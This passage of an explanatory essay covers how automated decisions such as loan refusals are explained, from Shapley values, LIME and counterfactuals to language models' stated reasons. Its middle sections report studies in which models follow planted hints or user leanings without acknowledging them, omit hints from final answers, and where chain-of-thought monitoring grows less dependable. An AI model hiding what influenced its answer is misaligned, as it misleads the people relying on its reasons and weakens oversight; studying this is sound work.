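Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only shares of this kind with three properties. The shares add up to the model's actual score, whereas LIME's formula gives 30.6 instead of 30. A missing feature gets no share. If a model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's share doesn't shrink. They also show that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if it uses the right weights, which force the formula to give exactly 30 for the applicant and 60 for the baseline.

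This proof applies only once somebody has decided what v(S) means. A bank can't run its model on an application with no income, so it has to fill the gap. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses the average score of cases that share the features in S. Filling in average values is a shortcut, which they justify by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear. The black box in the example isn't linear. An exact calculation also gets slow, since 20 features have more than a million combinations, so software often estimates the shares from a sample.

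Changing an input can change the score by a different amount than the input's Shapley value. Income accounts for 17.5 of the applicant's lost points, but an average income would raise her score by 25, from 30 to 55. She could easily misread the Shapley value as a prediction and expect a score of only 47.5, still short of the threshold.

### Searching for a change

A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose giving people such explanations for automated decisions. To produce one, a program looks for the altered application x′ that

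minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 50

where x is the real application, d measures the distance between the two, and 50 is this bank's threshold. The program tries out changes, runs the model on each, and reports the smallest one that reverses the decision.

In the loan example, changing either feature alone is enough to reach a score of 50. The applicant scores 55 with an average income and 50 without the missed payment. (She could probably reach 50 with a slightly below-average income.) Both scores are exact, because the bank ran the black box on the altered applications.

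Which change is smaller depends on how the bank measures distance. Suppose an extra $8,000 of income would bring her score up to 50. If the bank counts income in thousands of dollars, this is a change of 8, while removing one missed payment is a change of 1, so the program reports the missed payment. If the bank divides each change by how much that feature typically varies among applicants, say $20,000 for income and half a payment for missed payments, the income change becomes 0.4 and the missed-payment change becomes 2, so the program reports income. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, partly because some features are easier to change than others. The applicant might find a better-paid job, but she can't undo a missed payment.

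Wachter and colleagues took their idea of counterfactual explanation from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she wouldn't have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that a fact explains a belief, even a false one, if the person wouldn't have held the belief without that fact. In their example, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn, so the star sign explains the trust. Similarly, a counterfactual can show that a bank's score depends on income even if income is a poor guide to who repays.

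### Four true letters

The bank could now write any of these to the applicant:

- Your low income was the biggest factor and accounted for 17.5 of the 30 points you lost.
- With an average income, you would have scored 55 and got the loan.
- Without the missed payment, you would have scored 50 and got the loan.
- Compared with other people on low incomes, you lost 20 points, all because of your missed payment.

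The last letter also uses Shapley values, but with a different baseline. If the bank compares her with low-income applicants who haven't missed a payment, the baseline score is 50. Her income contributes zero because the baseline income is already low, so the missed payment gets the whole −20. American lenders with a readable scorecard already have a similar choice, since the commentary on Regulation B lets them pick between two comparison groups.

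All four letters are accurate, and the bank decides which to send. If it would rather not discuss how it treats poorer customers, it can send the third or the fourth. A customer who gets only one letter won't learn that neither problem alone would have been enough for a refusal. She also has no reason to ask about the extra 15-point deduction for having both, which is what the bank most needs to defend.

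### Faithfulness and how it fails

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) divides it into parts. A faithful explanation includes only features that influenced the output, leaves out only those that didn't, and covers the model's full rationale. The fourth letter does badly on this test because income did affect her score.

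An explanation can also agree with nearly all of a model's outputs and still be unfaithful. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS seems not to be linear. Race may therefore have compensated for the linear formula's poor fit, even if COMPAS does not use race. Unfaithful explanations can thus lead to false accusations as well as hide real faults. Rudin suggests calling formulas like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

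Explanations can also be unstable. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME's random sampling makes its explanations uncertain, although Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME was fairly robust to this randomness. The loan example shows how this can happen. If a sample contains only the applicant's own version, the version with low income alone and the average version, LIME fits a formula that takes off 10 for income and 20 for the missed payment. If the version with the missed payment alone replaces the one with low income alone, the formula takes off 25 for income and 5 for the missed payment. The main reason given for the refusal changes from the missed payment to low income, although the applicant and the model are the same.

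In practice LIME draws thousands of samples, so they would include all four versions of an application that has only four. But an application with 50 features that can each be switched has over a quadrillion versions, and they would miss almost all of those. A bank can check for random variation by rerunning LIME several times and seeing whether the explanation changes. This would not reveal the effect of a badly chosen width, which would be the same every time.

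### When the explainer would rather not explain

For a developer looking for bugs, four different explanations may be better than one. According to Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, a refused applicant's case is different because her interests conflict with the bank's. They call such a context adversarial. They call a context cooperative if everyone involved has the same goal, as when a company and the doctors who use its software want it to detect skin cancer. The bank knows that the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has an incentive to give her one that is hard to challenge.

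Bordt and colleagues identify several choices through which it could do this, and they tested the effects on standard datasets:

- **The method.** They applied four methods to one person's result from a model with 12 features. SHAP gave a large share to the first feature, while another method gave the most weight to the ninth.
- **The model.** A linear model and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, agreed on 94% of their predictions in a diabetes dataset. Their SHAP explanations could still differ for a person about whom they agreed.
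- **The counterfactual.** In a German credit dataset with 20 features, a common type of black box had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.
- **The baseline.** In a made-up example with two groups of people, changing the comparison group moved nearly all the blame from one feature to the other.

They also trained a model to classify breast tumours with 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of model on randomly assigned labels, so that there was no real pattern to learn. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. Shapley values only describe how a model gets from inputs to outputs, so they can look normal even when the model is useless.

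Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated black box usually has no unique "true reason" for a decision, so nobody can say which of two reasonable explanations is correct. This is somewhat overstated. The table of four scores shows completely and accurately how the two features affected the applicant, and it doesn't depend on an explanation method. The ambiguity appears when the bank reduces the four scores to two numbers or one sentence. But with 20 features the bank has to reduce the scores somehow, and it will know which ways of doing so suit it best.

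A regulator could prescribe a method and a baseline to stop a bank from picking the explanation it prefers for a given model. The bank could still choose whichever of two equally accurate models has more convenient explanations, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an outside examiner could object to that choice.

They think an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. To check whether an explanation matches the model, she needs to be able to run the model on her own cases. If she can do that, she can test directly whether it discriminates, and she doesn't need explanations chosen by someone with an interest in hiding the problem. This is good advice for an examiner, but an applicant who can't run the model has only the bank's letter to go on.

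In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) survey over 300 publications, including research on "fairwashing", in which a company builds a stand-in model that looks fair to anyone who relies on explanations. They argue that post hoc methods can never certify that a model judges every group by the same criteria. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in their group, and both get loans. But the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other, so comparing approvals wouldn't reveal the difference.

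Popoola and Sheppard think the barrier is permanent, because data on past decisions can't show how a model would have treated someone from another group unless researchers make assumptions about cause and effect. If the model takes group membership as an input, an examiner can switch it and rerun the model. The argument is stronger when the model uses inputs related to group membership, such as postcodes or job histories. The examiner then has to decide which of those would also have been different, because she can't find that out by running the model.

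### "Insincere-by-design"

Babic and Cohen criticise post hoc methods even when nobody is manipulating them. They call the methods "insincere-by-design", by which they mean that the explanations don't give the real grounds for a decision but look as if they do. (They add that they don't mean to ascribe personhood to an algorithm.)

In one hypothetical example, a law school uses a neural network to admit students based on their university grades and their scores on the LSAT, an admissions test. The school explains its decisions with a straight line that roughly follows the network's boundary between acceptance and rejection. According to the line, a student with an LSAT score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. A rejected student with that score who believes the explanation could raise her average to 3.1, apply again and be rejected again.

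The school could draw a separate line for each student, as LIME does. Babic and Cohen think this makes the insincerity worse. In their comparison, a woman turns a man down, saying she never dates anyone under six feet, and he later sees her with someone who is 5′8″. Two rejected students who compare their explanations could find that each would have got in under the other's formula.

The comparison is fair if the school presents each line as its admissions rule, but less fair if it tells each student that the line holds only for applicants very similar to them, because lines fitted to different people, like Steve and Stacey, are bound to differ.

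Babic and Cohen also compare explanation algorithms to a court clerk who has to explain why a judge denied a prisoner parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. He tells the prisoner he was denied parole because he didn't have one, although the judge may never have thought about diplomas. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, the clerk's method would have supported an explanation based on T-shirts just as well. Babic and Cohen say that explanation algorithms can't distinguish between these two explanations either.

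The clerk can only look at past decisions, while LIME can rerun the model. If the clerk could send the same prisoner back to the judge with only the colour of his T-shirt changed, he would find that the colour made no difference. The comparison with the clerk works well for ProPublica's formula, which described a pattern in scores that COMPAS had already produced. It works less well for methods that change the inputs and observe the result, and least well for counterfactuals, which anyone with access to the model can check.

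Babic and Cohen would prefer the clerk to admit that he doesn't know the judge's reasons and to say only that her decision is defensible. This is more honest than inventing a reason, and it anticipates their later argument, with Savulescu, that people should get justifications. But a bank is rarely that ignorant about its own model. It can find out within seconds that the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment.

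### Using a model that people can read

Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by using an interpretable model. In the loan example, the bank could publish a rule that takes off 10 points for low income, 5 for a missed payment and a further 15 if both apply. The applicant would see the combined deduction immediately, and the bank would not have to choose a baseline.

Rudin argues that being able to read a model often helps people improve it. This is her reply to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text repair notes and cable records from as far back as the 1890s. Switching between algorithms changed the accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, and their most accurate models were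 simple ones.

Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is, which judges are supposed to consider themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see it immediately if the formula were public.

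As of 2018, Rudin had not come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box. Babic and Cohen accept that interpretable models do what people want from explanations, but they expect a real loss of accuracy in some areas, including parts of medicine. Both positions are compatible with checking case by case. For example, a lender can compare an interpretable model with a black box on its own records before choosing.

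Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, observes that a decision tree can't replace a language model, and proposes using the language model for only part of the job. In a decision about welfare benefits, for example, the language model would read the claimant's documents and extract facts such as income and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts affect each other's probability, would then do the reasoning. Experts would design the network in advance, and a claimant could challenge any link in it. But the language model could still misread a document, and Leonelli describes translating text into the network's variables as an unsolved problem.

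### A defence from medicine

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that these explanations have value even though they only approximate a black box. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and patients rely on doctors whose stated reasons may not match the mental process behind a diagnosis.

The best evidence for these explanations is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the areas of the image that had influenced its output. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

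This result is interesting because Rudin singles out such highlighting as uninformative. In one of her examples, the highlighted areas look almost the same whether the supposed explanation is for "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". Highlighting shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. If the system reports a lesion and highlights a rib, though, a radiologist can look at the rib and judge for herself what is there.

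Hatherley and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations didn't help or made teams less accurate, so they defend post hoc explanations as one useful tool among several. Their defence fits what Bordt and colleagues call cooperative contexts, where the hospital and the radiologist both want the right diagnosis. It offers much less to a loan applicant, who has no equivalent of the X-ray to look at and whose bank may prefer that she not find a mistake.

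### Marks out of five under the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which methods come closest to what the EU's AI Act requires. They rated ten of them from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and faithfulness, and weighted each property by how strongly they thought a given article demands it. These are some of their ratings:

| | LIME | SHAP | DiCE (counterfactuals) |
|---|---|---|---|
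| **Includes only features that had an influence** | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| **Leaves out no feature that had an influence** | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| **Stability** | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Resistance to manipulation** | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Brevity** | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Their formula gives SHAP the highest score, 0.80 out of 1, for Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision. DiCE scores 0.67 and LIME 0.40.

The ratings are informed opinions. ChatGPT produced the first drafts, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every score after reviewing the literature. They state that a high score isn't proof of compliance and that the ratings only compare these ten methods with each other. The top marks for SHAP seem generous, because they assume exact calculation and don't account for the possibility that a bank picks a convenient baseline. With low-income applicants as the baseline, SHAP gave no share to a feature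 that had caused the applicant's rejection.

Leonelli concludes nearly the opposite, that post hoc methods can't provide the contestability the AI Act implicitly demands. On this view, someone who challenges a SHAP explanation is only challenging an approximation that has no formal relationship to the model's reasoning. That is too strong as a general claim, since exact Shapley values add up to the model's actual score and anyone who can run the model can recalculate them. But it does apply to an applicant who receives two numbers and can't access the model. A bank that sends her Shapley values could at least name its baseline and tell her what her score would have been with each feature corrected, which here takes two reruns.

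## Reasons that language models state for their own answers

A bank that uses a language model to assess applications can get reasons without LIME or SHAP, because the model can write them. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. The model can give reasons before it answers, in a series of reasoning steps called a chain of thought. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, usually put them in a separate thinking text that users may never see. Someone can also ask the model for an explanation after it has answered.

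An explanation requested after a language model answers can't have produced the answer. The model generates the explanation from both the question and the answer, so if someone changed the answer from "refuse" to "approve" before asking for the explanation, the model might well defend the approval.

A chain of thought is more promising because the answer comes after it and can depend on it. But the model does a huge number of calculations for every token, and the text records only the tokens. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that many leading models become more accurate when meaningless filler text precedes the answer. In one of two tests, filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 61.7% to 91.7%, while GPT-5.2 gained only three points and did slightly worse with filler on the other test. The filler contained no reasoning, so the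 models that improved must have done the extra work without writing it down. Models can also keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, according to evidence cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test stated reasons by planting an influence they know about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
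2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its stated reasons acknowledge the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which they do.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found models followed suggested answers and patterns in the order of the options without mentioning either in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation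 includes what influenced the answer.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and bigger models didn't reliably acknowledge the hint more often.

Most of the apparent progress since 2025 may come from how Young measured it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, perhaps because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of an acknowledgement. A second automated method, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

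Models acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those about a professor's opinion, and 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. Many case files contain an expert's opinion or an earlier decision, like the hints that models acknowledged less often, but few contain a stolen answer key.

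Young also searched the thinking text and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. Such words appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the hint could also be left out because the final answer is a short summary. Either way, an applicant who receives only the final answer usually won't find out about the hint.

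In an office, the influence may come from information outside the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also received evidence of the user's leanings, for instance that she was a conservative. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history, and it came either in her message or through a software tool the model could call.

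The answers followed the user's leanings about half the time. Gema and colleagues then checked whether the chain of thought included a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the evidence. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the evidence was raw, and less often when it came through a tool than in the user's message. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. A caseworker's assistant that looks up old emails and notes would face both conditions, because it would get raw evidence through a tool.

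### What an omission proves

These tests count every omission as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the reasoning may just be incomplete. Any readable account has to leave out most of the model's calculations, and the steps it includes may still have helped to produce the answer. They ran two other tests on chains of thought that had failed the hint test. One replaces the whole chain with three dots, and the other makes the model unlearn a single step. If the answer changes, the chain or the step mattered. For some models, more than half of the chains that had failed the hint test passed one of the other two.

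Zaman and Srivastava also gave the model several attempts. For one small model and the hint about a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model often leaves out the hint for brevity. But if each chain had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did so would still be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A doctor normally reads only one rationale, which at that rate would leave out the hint nine times out of ten. When the hint was in the question's metadata, more attempts made little difference.

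An omission doesn't mean the rest of the reasoning is made up, but someone who has to judge the answer still needs to know about the professor.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a stronger case for reading chains of thought in its 2025 paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. The paper compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad. If a model can't do a task without the scratchpad, its reasoning has to appear there in some form.

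METR tested this with maths problems that were too hard for the models, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took some work, such as solving a brainteaser from an email exchange and adding 4 to the result. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't have used the clue without writing something down. Only three were plausible cases of the model neither showing its working nor mentioning the clue. A second model, which saw the problem and the response but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases in which the first model had used a clue. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the cases without one.

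The detector also caught about 99% of cases with easy clues, but those may be easier to catch in maths than in lending. A correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious if the steps don't lead to it. When a remark in the file influences a loan refusal, the stated reason can be an ordinary paragraph about income that shows no sign of that influence.

METR's argument also depends on how much a model can do without writing anything down, and the experiments with filler text suggest that some newer models can do a lot. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for overseeing advanced AI systems.

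### A true reason that doesn't help

A language model's explanation is much easier to check when something else made the decision. Many benefit offices and computer systems apply fixed rules, and a language model only has to explain the result, so anyone with the rules can work out the real reasons exactly. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) used this to test whether people who acted on such explanations would get what they had asked for.

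In one test case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough for a refusal. Google's Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation, but it didn't mention the home. If the family brought its assets below the limit and reapplied, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

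Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing the person's request. A reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are. An explanation is recourse-valid only if the changeable facts it cites include at least one from every reason. The family's two reasons have no fact in common, so an explanation that gives only one of them is not recourse-valid. If all the reasons share a fact, one complete reason is enough.

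This makes the problem predictable from the rules alone. Of the seven rule systems in the study, three are simplified versions of the American rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four control access to computer systems. In six of the seven, 95% to 100% of the refusals with at least two reasons had no single reason that was enough. The exception was a system whose reasons all involved the user's role.

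Arunkumar V then drew 60 refusals from each system, half with one reason and half with several, and had 20 language models explain them. The models ranged from small open-weight ones to five leading commercial ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. The larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons. Each model received the rules, the case and the decision, and by default had to write two to four sentences for an audit log. It answered every prompt five times. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing them could reverse the decision.

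For refusals with several reasons, the 11 smallest models gave recourse-valid explanations 23% to 70% of the time. Four mid-sized models managed 44% to 97%, and the five commercial models 92% to 99%. Letting four of the open-weight models reason at length first raised their rates from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. All groups did worse as the number of reasons increased:

| Reasons for the refusal | 11 small models | Four open-weight models reasoning at length | Five commercial models |
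|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| **Two** | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| **Three** | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| **Four or more** | 12% | 76% | 84% |

Checking whether an explanation was true didn't help find the failures. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% would have led to another refusal if the person had acted on them.

Three other language models, acting as judges, also missed the problem when asked whether the reasons were correct. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5, and their ratings barely distinguished the useful explanations from the useless ones. The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, did far better when asked whether changing exactly the facts the explanation named would get the request approved. Its score for distinguishing useful explanations from useless ones rose from 0.62 to 0.97, where 0.5 is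 chance and 1 is perfect. The weakest judge reached only 0.67 on the same question.

An explanation counts as recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would work, whether or not it describes that change, so even the good results are an upper limit on how often applicants could succeed by following the advice. Arunkumar V asked 13 of the models to address the applicant directly, then applied the changes they suggested. These changes worked 8% to 56% of the time, although 37% to 95% of the same explanations were recourse-valid.

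Asking the model what the person should change made almost no difference in the three models tested. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped more, raising the rates of 14 open-weight models by 14 to 61 percentage points. It works better still if the office calculates all the reasons itself and has the model put them into words, which brought three of the smaller models to an average of 95%. An office shouldn't ask a model to explain a decision without giving it the rules. Without them, the best open-weight model fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

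The test cases were combinations of facts, not real applicants, so the study can't show how often people receive explanations like the one about the family's assets. In the three benefit programmes, between 45% and 86% of the refusals with several reasons rested partly on something the applicant couldn't change, such as immigration status. The most useful explanation would make clear that no advice could help these applicants, but the study didn't measure whether the models' explanations did this.

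American lenders face a version of this problem even without language models. The commentary on Regulation B advises that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. If a fifth reason is enough by itself to justify refusal, a lender that follows this advice can refuse her again after she has fixed the four problems it listed.

### Judging whether a justification is complete

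For many decisions under written rules, there is no program to check the explanation. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied cases in *RGDT-Bench* in which the language model both makes the decision and justifies it. In their opening example, two responses correctly reject a claim. One cites a missed deadline, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The other accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it. Checking only the decisions would give both responses full marks.

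Researchers had six open-weight models decide questions about policies, contracts, administrative rules and basketball trades, and compared the grounds the models stated with those the rules required. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions came with incomplete or inconsistent grounds. For the best model, the figure was 24.8%. Telling the models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence lowered the average by only one or two percentage points.

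Zhao and colleagues use a strict standard, under which a justification that proves its conclusion can still count as incomplete if it omits another required point. The 40.2% figure is therefore not the share of bad arguments. Omissions can still matter, though. The family that was told only about its assets also received a sound argument for refusing it, but still needed to hear the rest.

Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 existing automated judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on correct decisions only. The best scored 57% at telling complete justifications from incomplete ones, where guessing scores 50%. One judge passed 98% of the complete justifications but caught only about 10% of the incomplete ones. A model they trained for the job scored 69% and still missed about two thirds of the incomplete justifications. An office that has a second model approve the first model's reasons therefore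 gets a weak check, unless it can ask a more definite question, such as whether fixing the stated problems would change the result.

### Signing a model's rationale

Suppose an official at a benefits agency asks a language model whether to refuse a claim, then copies its rationale into the decision letter. The letter gives her reasons truthfully if she checked each point against the file and the rules before signing, and would have rejected the recommendation if she had found the points wrong. This is true even if the model reached its answer some other way. But if she signed because the model is usually right, her real reason was the model's recommendation, which she left out of the letter.

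This lets a careful official check a doubtful rationale and adopt it as her own, much as Susan could ask Dave about food instead of relying on what a model had inferred. But the official can check only the points the rationale includes, and the hint tests show that the points it omits can matter most.

If a model's rationale leaves out something that influenced its answer, a doctor may count the same opinion twice. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, which are equally likely at first. His family doctor, who is right 70% of the time in such cases, writes in the referral that it is probably the first. A hospital doctor gives the referral and the scans to a model that is right 80% of the time when it works from scans alone. The model agrees with the family doctor, and its rationale discusses only the scans. If the two opinions are independent, the chance that they are right is 0.56 /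 (0.56 + 0.06), or about 90%. If the model simply followed the referral, the chance is still 70%, but a hospital doctor who took the rationale at face value would put it at 90%.

She may also have been told that the rationale explains the model's answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reviewed recent papers that used chains of thought and found that 16 of the 42 on medical AI treated the chains as a way to make a model interpretable.

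The hospital can run the hint test on its own cases by deleting the family doctor's opinion from the referral, asking the model again, and seeing whether the answer changes. Ideally, it would repeat this several times, since a model's answers can vary between runs. Or it can keep such opinions out of the model's input from the start. Both methods work only for influences that somebody has thought of. Checking is easier for the benefits agency if its rules are fixed. Before sending a refusal, it can change the facts that the letter cites to acceptable ones and apply the rules again. If the result is still a refusal, the letter is missing a reason.

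## Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

If a bank's letter gives every reason for a refusal, the applicant can learn what to change before she applies again. Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a different decision next time, while accepting the present one as correct. But the applicant may think the refusal was a mistake and want the bank to reverse it. Contestability is a person's ability to show that the present decision is wrong and have it reversed.

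### Changing the next decision or the last one

Recourse matters because people make long plans. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, describe someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to look after a family. If the bank refuses and she can't find out what would change its answer, the whole plan fails. (They use "recourse" more broadly, for any dependable way to reverse a harmful decision.)

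Advice that helps with recourse is often useless for contesting a decision. Huang and Grote point out that recourse is about things a person can change, such as her work experience, while many grounds for complaint are about things she can't, such as her race or age.

How much evidence an applicant needs depends on what she wants the bank to do. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, which requires enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to start a review, from an overturn standard, which requires enough to reverse the decision. They define contestability by the triggering standard. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König ask what should lead to a reversal, which is partly why they judge explanations so harshly.

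### Three ways to judge a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues begin with three definitions. In each, 1 means that the bank approves the loan and 0 means that it refuses:

- The **normatively correct decision** is d* = y, where y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would default.
- The **epistemically correct decision** is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x is her true features, p(x) is the real probability that someone with those features repays, and τ is the threshold the bank has chosen.
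- The **actual decision** is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p̂ is the model's estimate of that probability, and x̃ is the features the bank has on file.

The threshold τ depends on how much risk the bank accepts. In the earlier example of 1,000 refusals, where a default cost the bank $5,000 and a repaid loan earned it $1,000, τ would be about 0.83. "Normatively correct" is also relative to the bank, and means only that the decision fits the bank's aim of lending to people who repay.

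If the model's estimates are good whenever the file is accurate, those 1,000 refusals fall into four groups:

| | Number | Normatively correct? | Epistemically correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate file, would have defaulted** | 695 | Yes | Yes |
| **Accurate file, would have repaid** | 255 | No | Yes |
| **Wrong income on file, would have repaid** | 45 | No | No |
| **Wrong income on file, would have defaulted** | 5 | Yes | No |

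An applicant who was refused a loan would most like to prove that she would have repaid it. She usually can't, since she never got the loan. She has a better chance of showing that the refusal was epistemically wrong.

### When an explanation defies common sense

People who hope an explanation can show that a decision was wrong argue that it shows how the model treats a feature, and that people know from experience how that feature should matter. If the two conflict, the argument goes, the model has made an error, and a refused loan applicant has grounds to contest the decision. For example, LIME's formula might show that asking for a bigger loan improves her chances.

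Freiesleben and colleagues credit Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, with the most detailed version of this argument, though Selbst and Barocas doubt it themselves. They agree that people usually rely on intuition to get from a description of a model to a judgement about it, but argue that people value machine learning partly because it finds patterns that defy intuition. When a model conflicts with intuition, the intuition may therefore be wrong. They prefer explanations of how the developers built the model.

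Freiesleben and colleagues assume, in the argument's favor, that the intuition is correct. They prove that even then, the clash shows only that the model has made an error about the applicant or someone with similar features. The error may be a wrong decision or just a wrong probability.

Their counterexamples all use the same invented model, which is easiest to picture as a lender's. Each applicant has a single feature, x, between 0 and 1, and her true chance of repaying is also x. The lender's threshold is 0.5, so it should approve everyone with x above 0.5. But the model's estimate is 2x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − 2x above it, so the estimate peaks at x = 0.5 and then falls. "Near" means within 0.1.

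| x | True chance of repayment | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.20** | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| **0.26** | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |
| **0.49** | 49% | 98% | Refuse | Approve |
| **0.55** | 55% | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| **0.60** | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| **0.80** | 80% | 40% | Approve | Refuse |

A counterfactual explanation can conflict with the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. Suppose the applicant at 0.20 learns that she would have got the loan at 0.26. (The paper uses 0.25, which the model would also refuse.) If the two cases deserve the same decision, the lender must be wrong about one of them. Here both deserve a refusal, so the mistake is the approval at 0.26. The applicant has no grounds to contest her refusal, even though the explanation is accurate and the intuition is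 correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar clash in a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. A decision tree rejected someone who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. This looks absurd, but it doesn't settle whether the applicant should have got the smaller loan or shouldn't have been able to get the larger one. (The tree was a deliberately poor model. It was right 68% of the time, and approving everybody would have been right 70% of the time.)

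The counterfactual narrows the error down to two cases. Suppose 10% of a bank's refusals and 5% of its approvals are epistemically wrong, independently of each other. Once an applicant knows that exactly one of the two decisions is wrong, the chance that it is her refusal rises from 10% to 68%. That should be enough for a review, though it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

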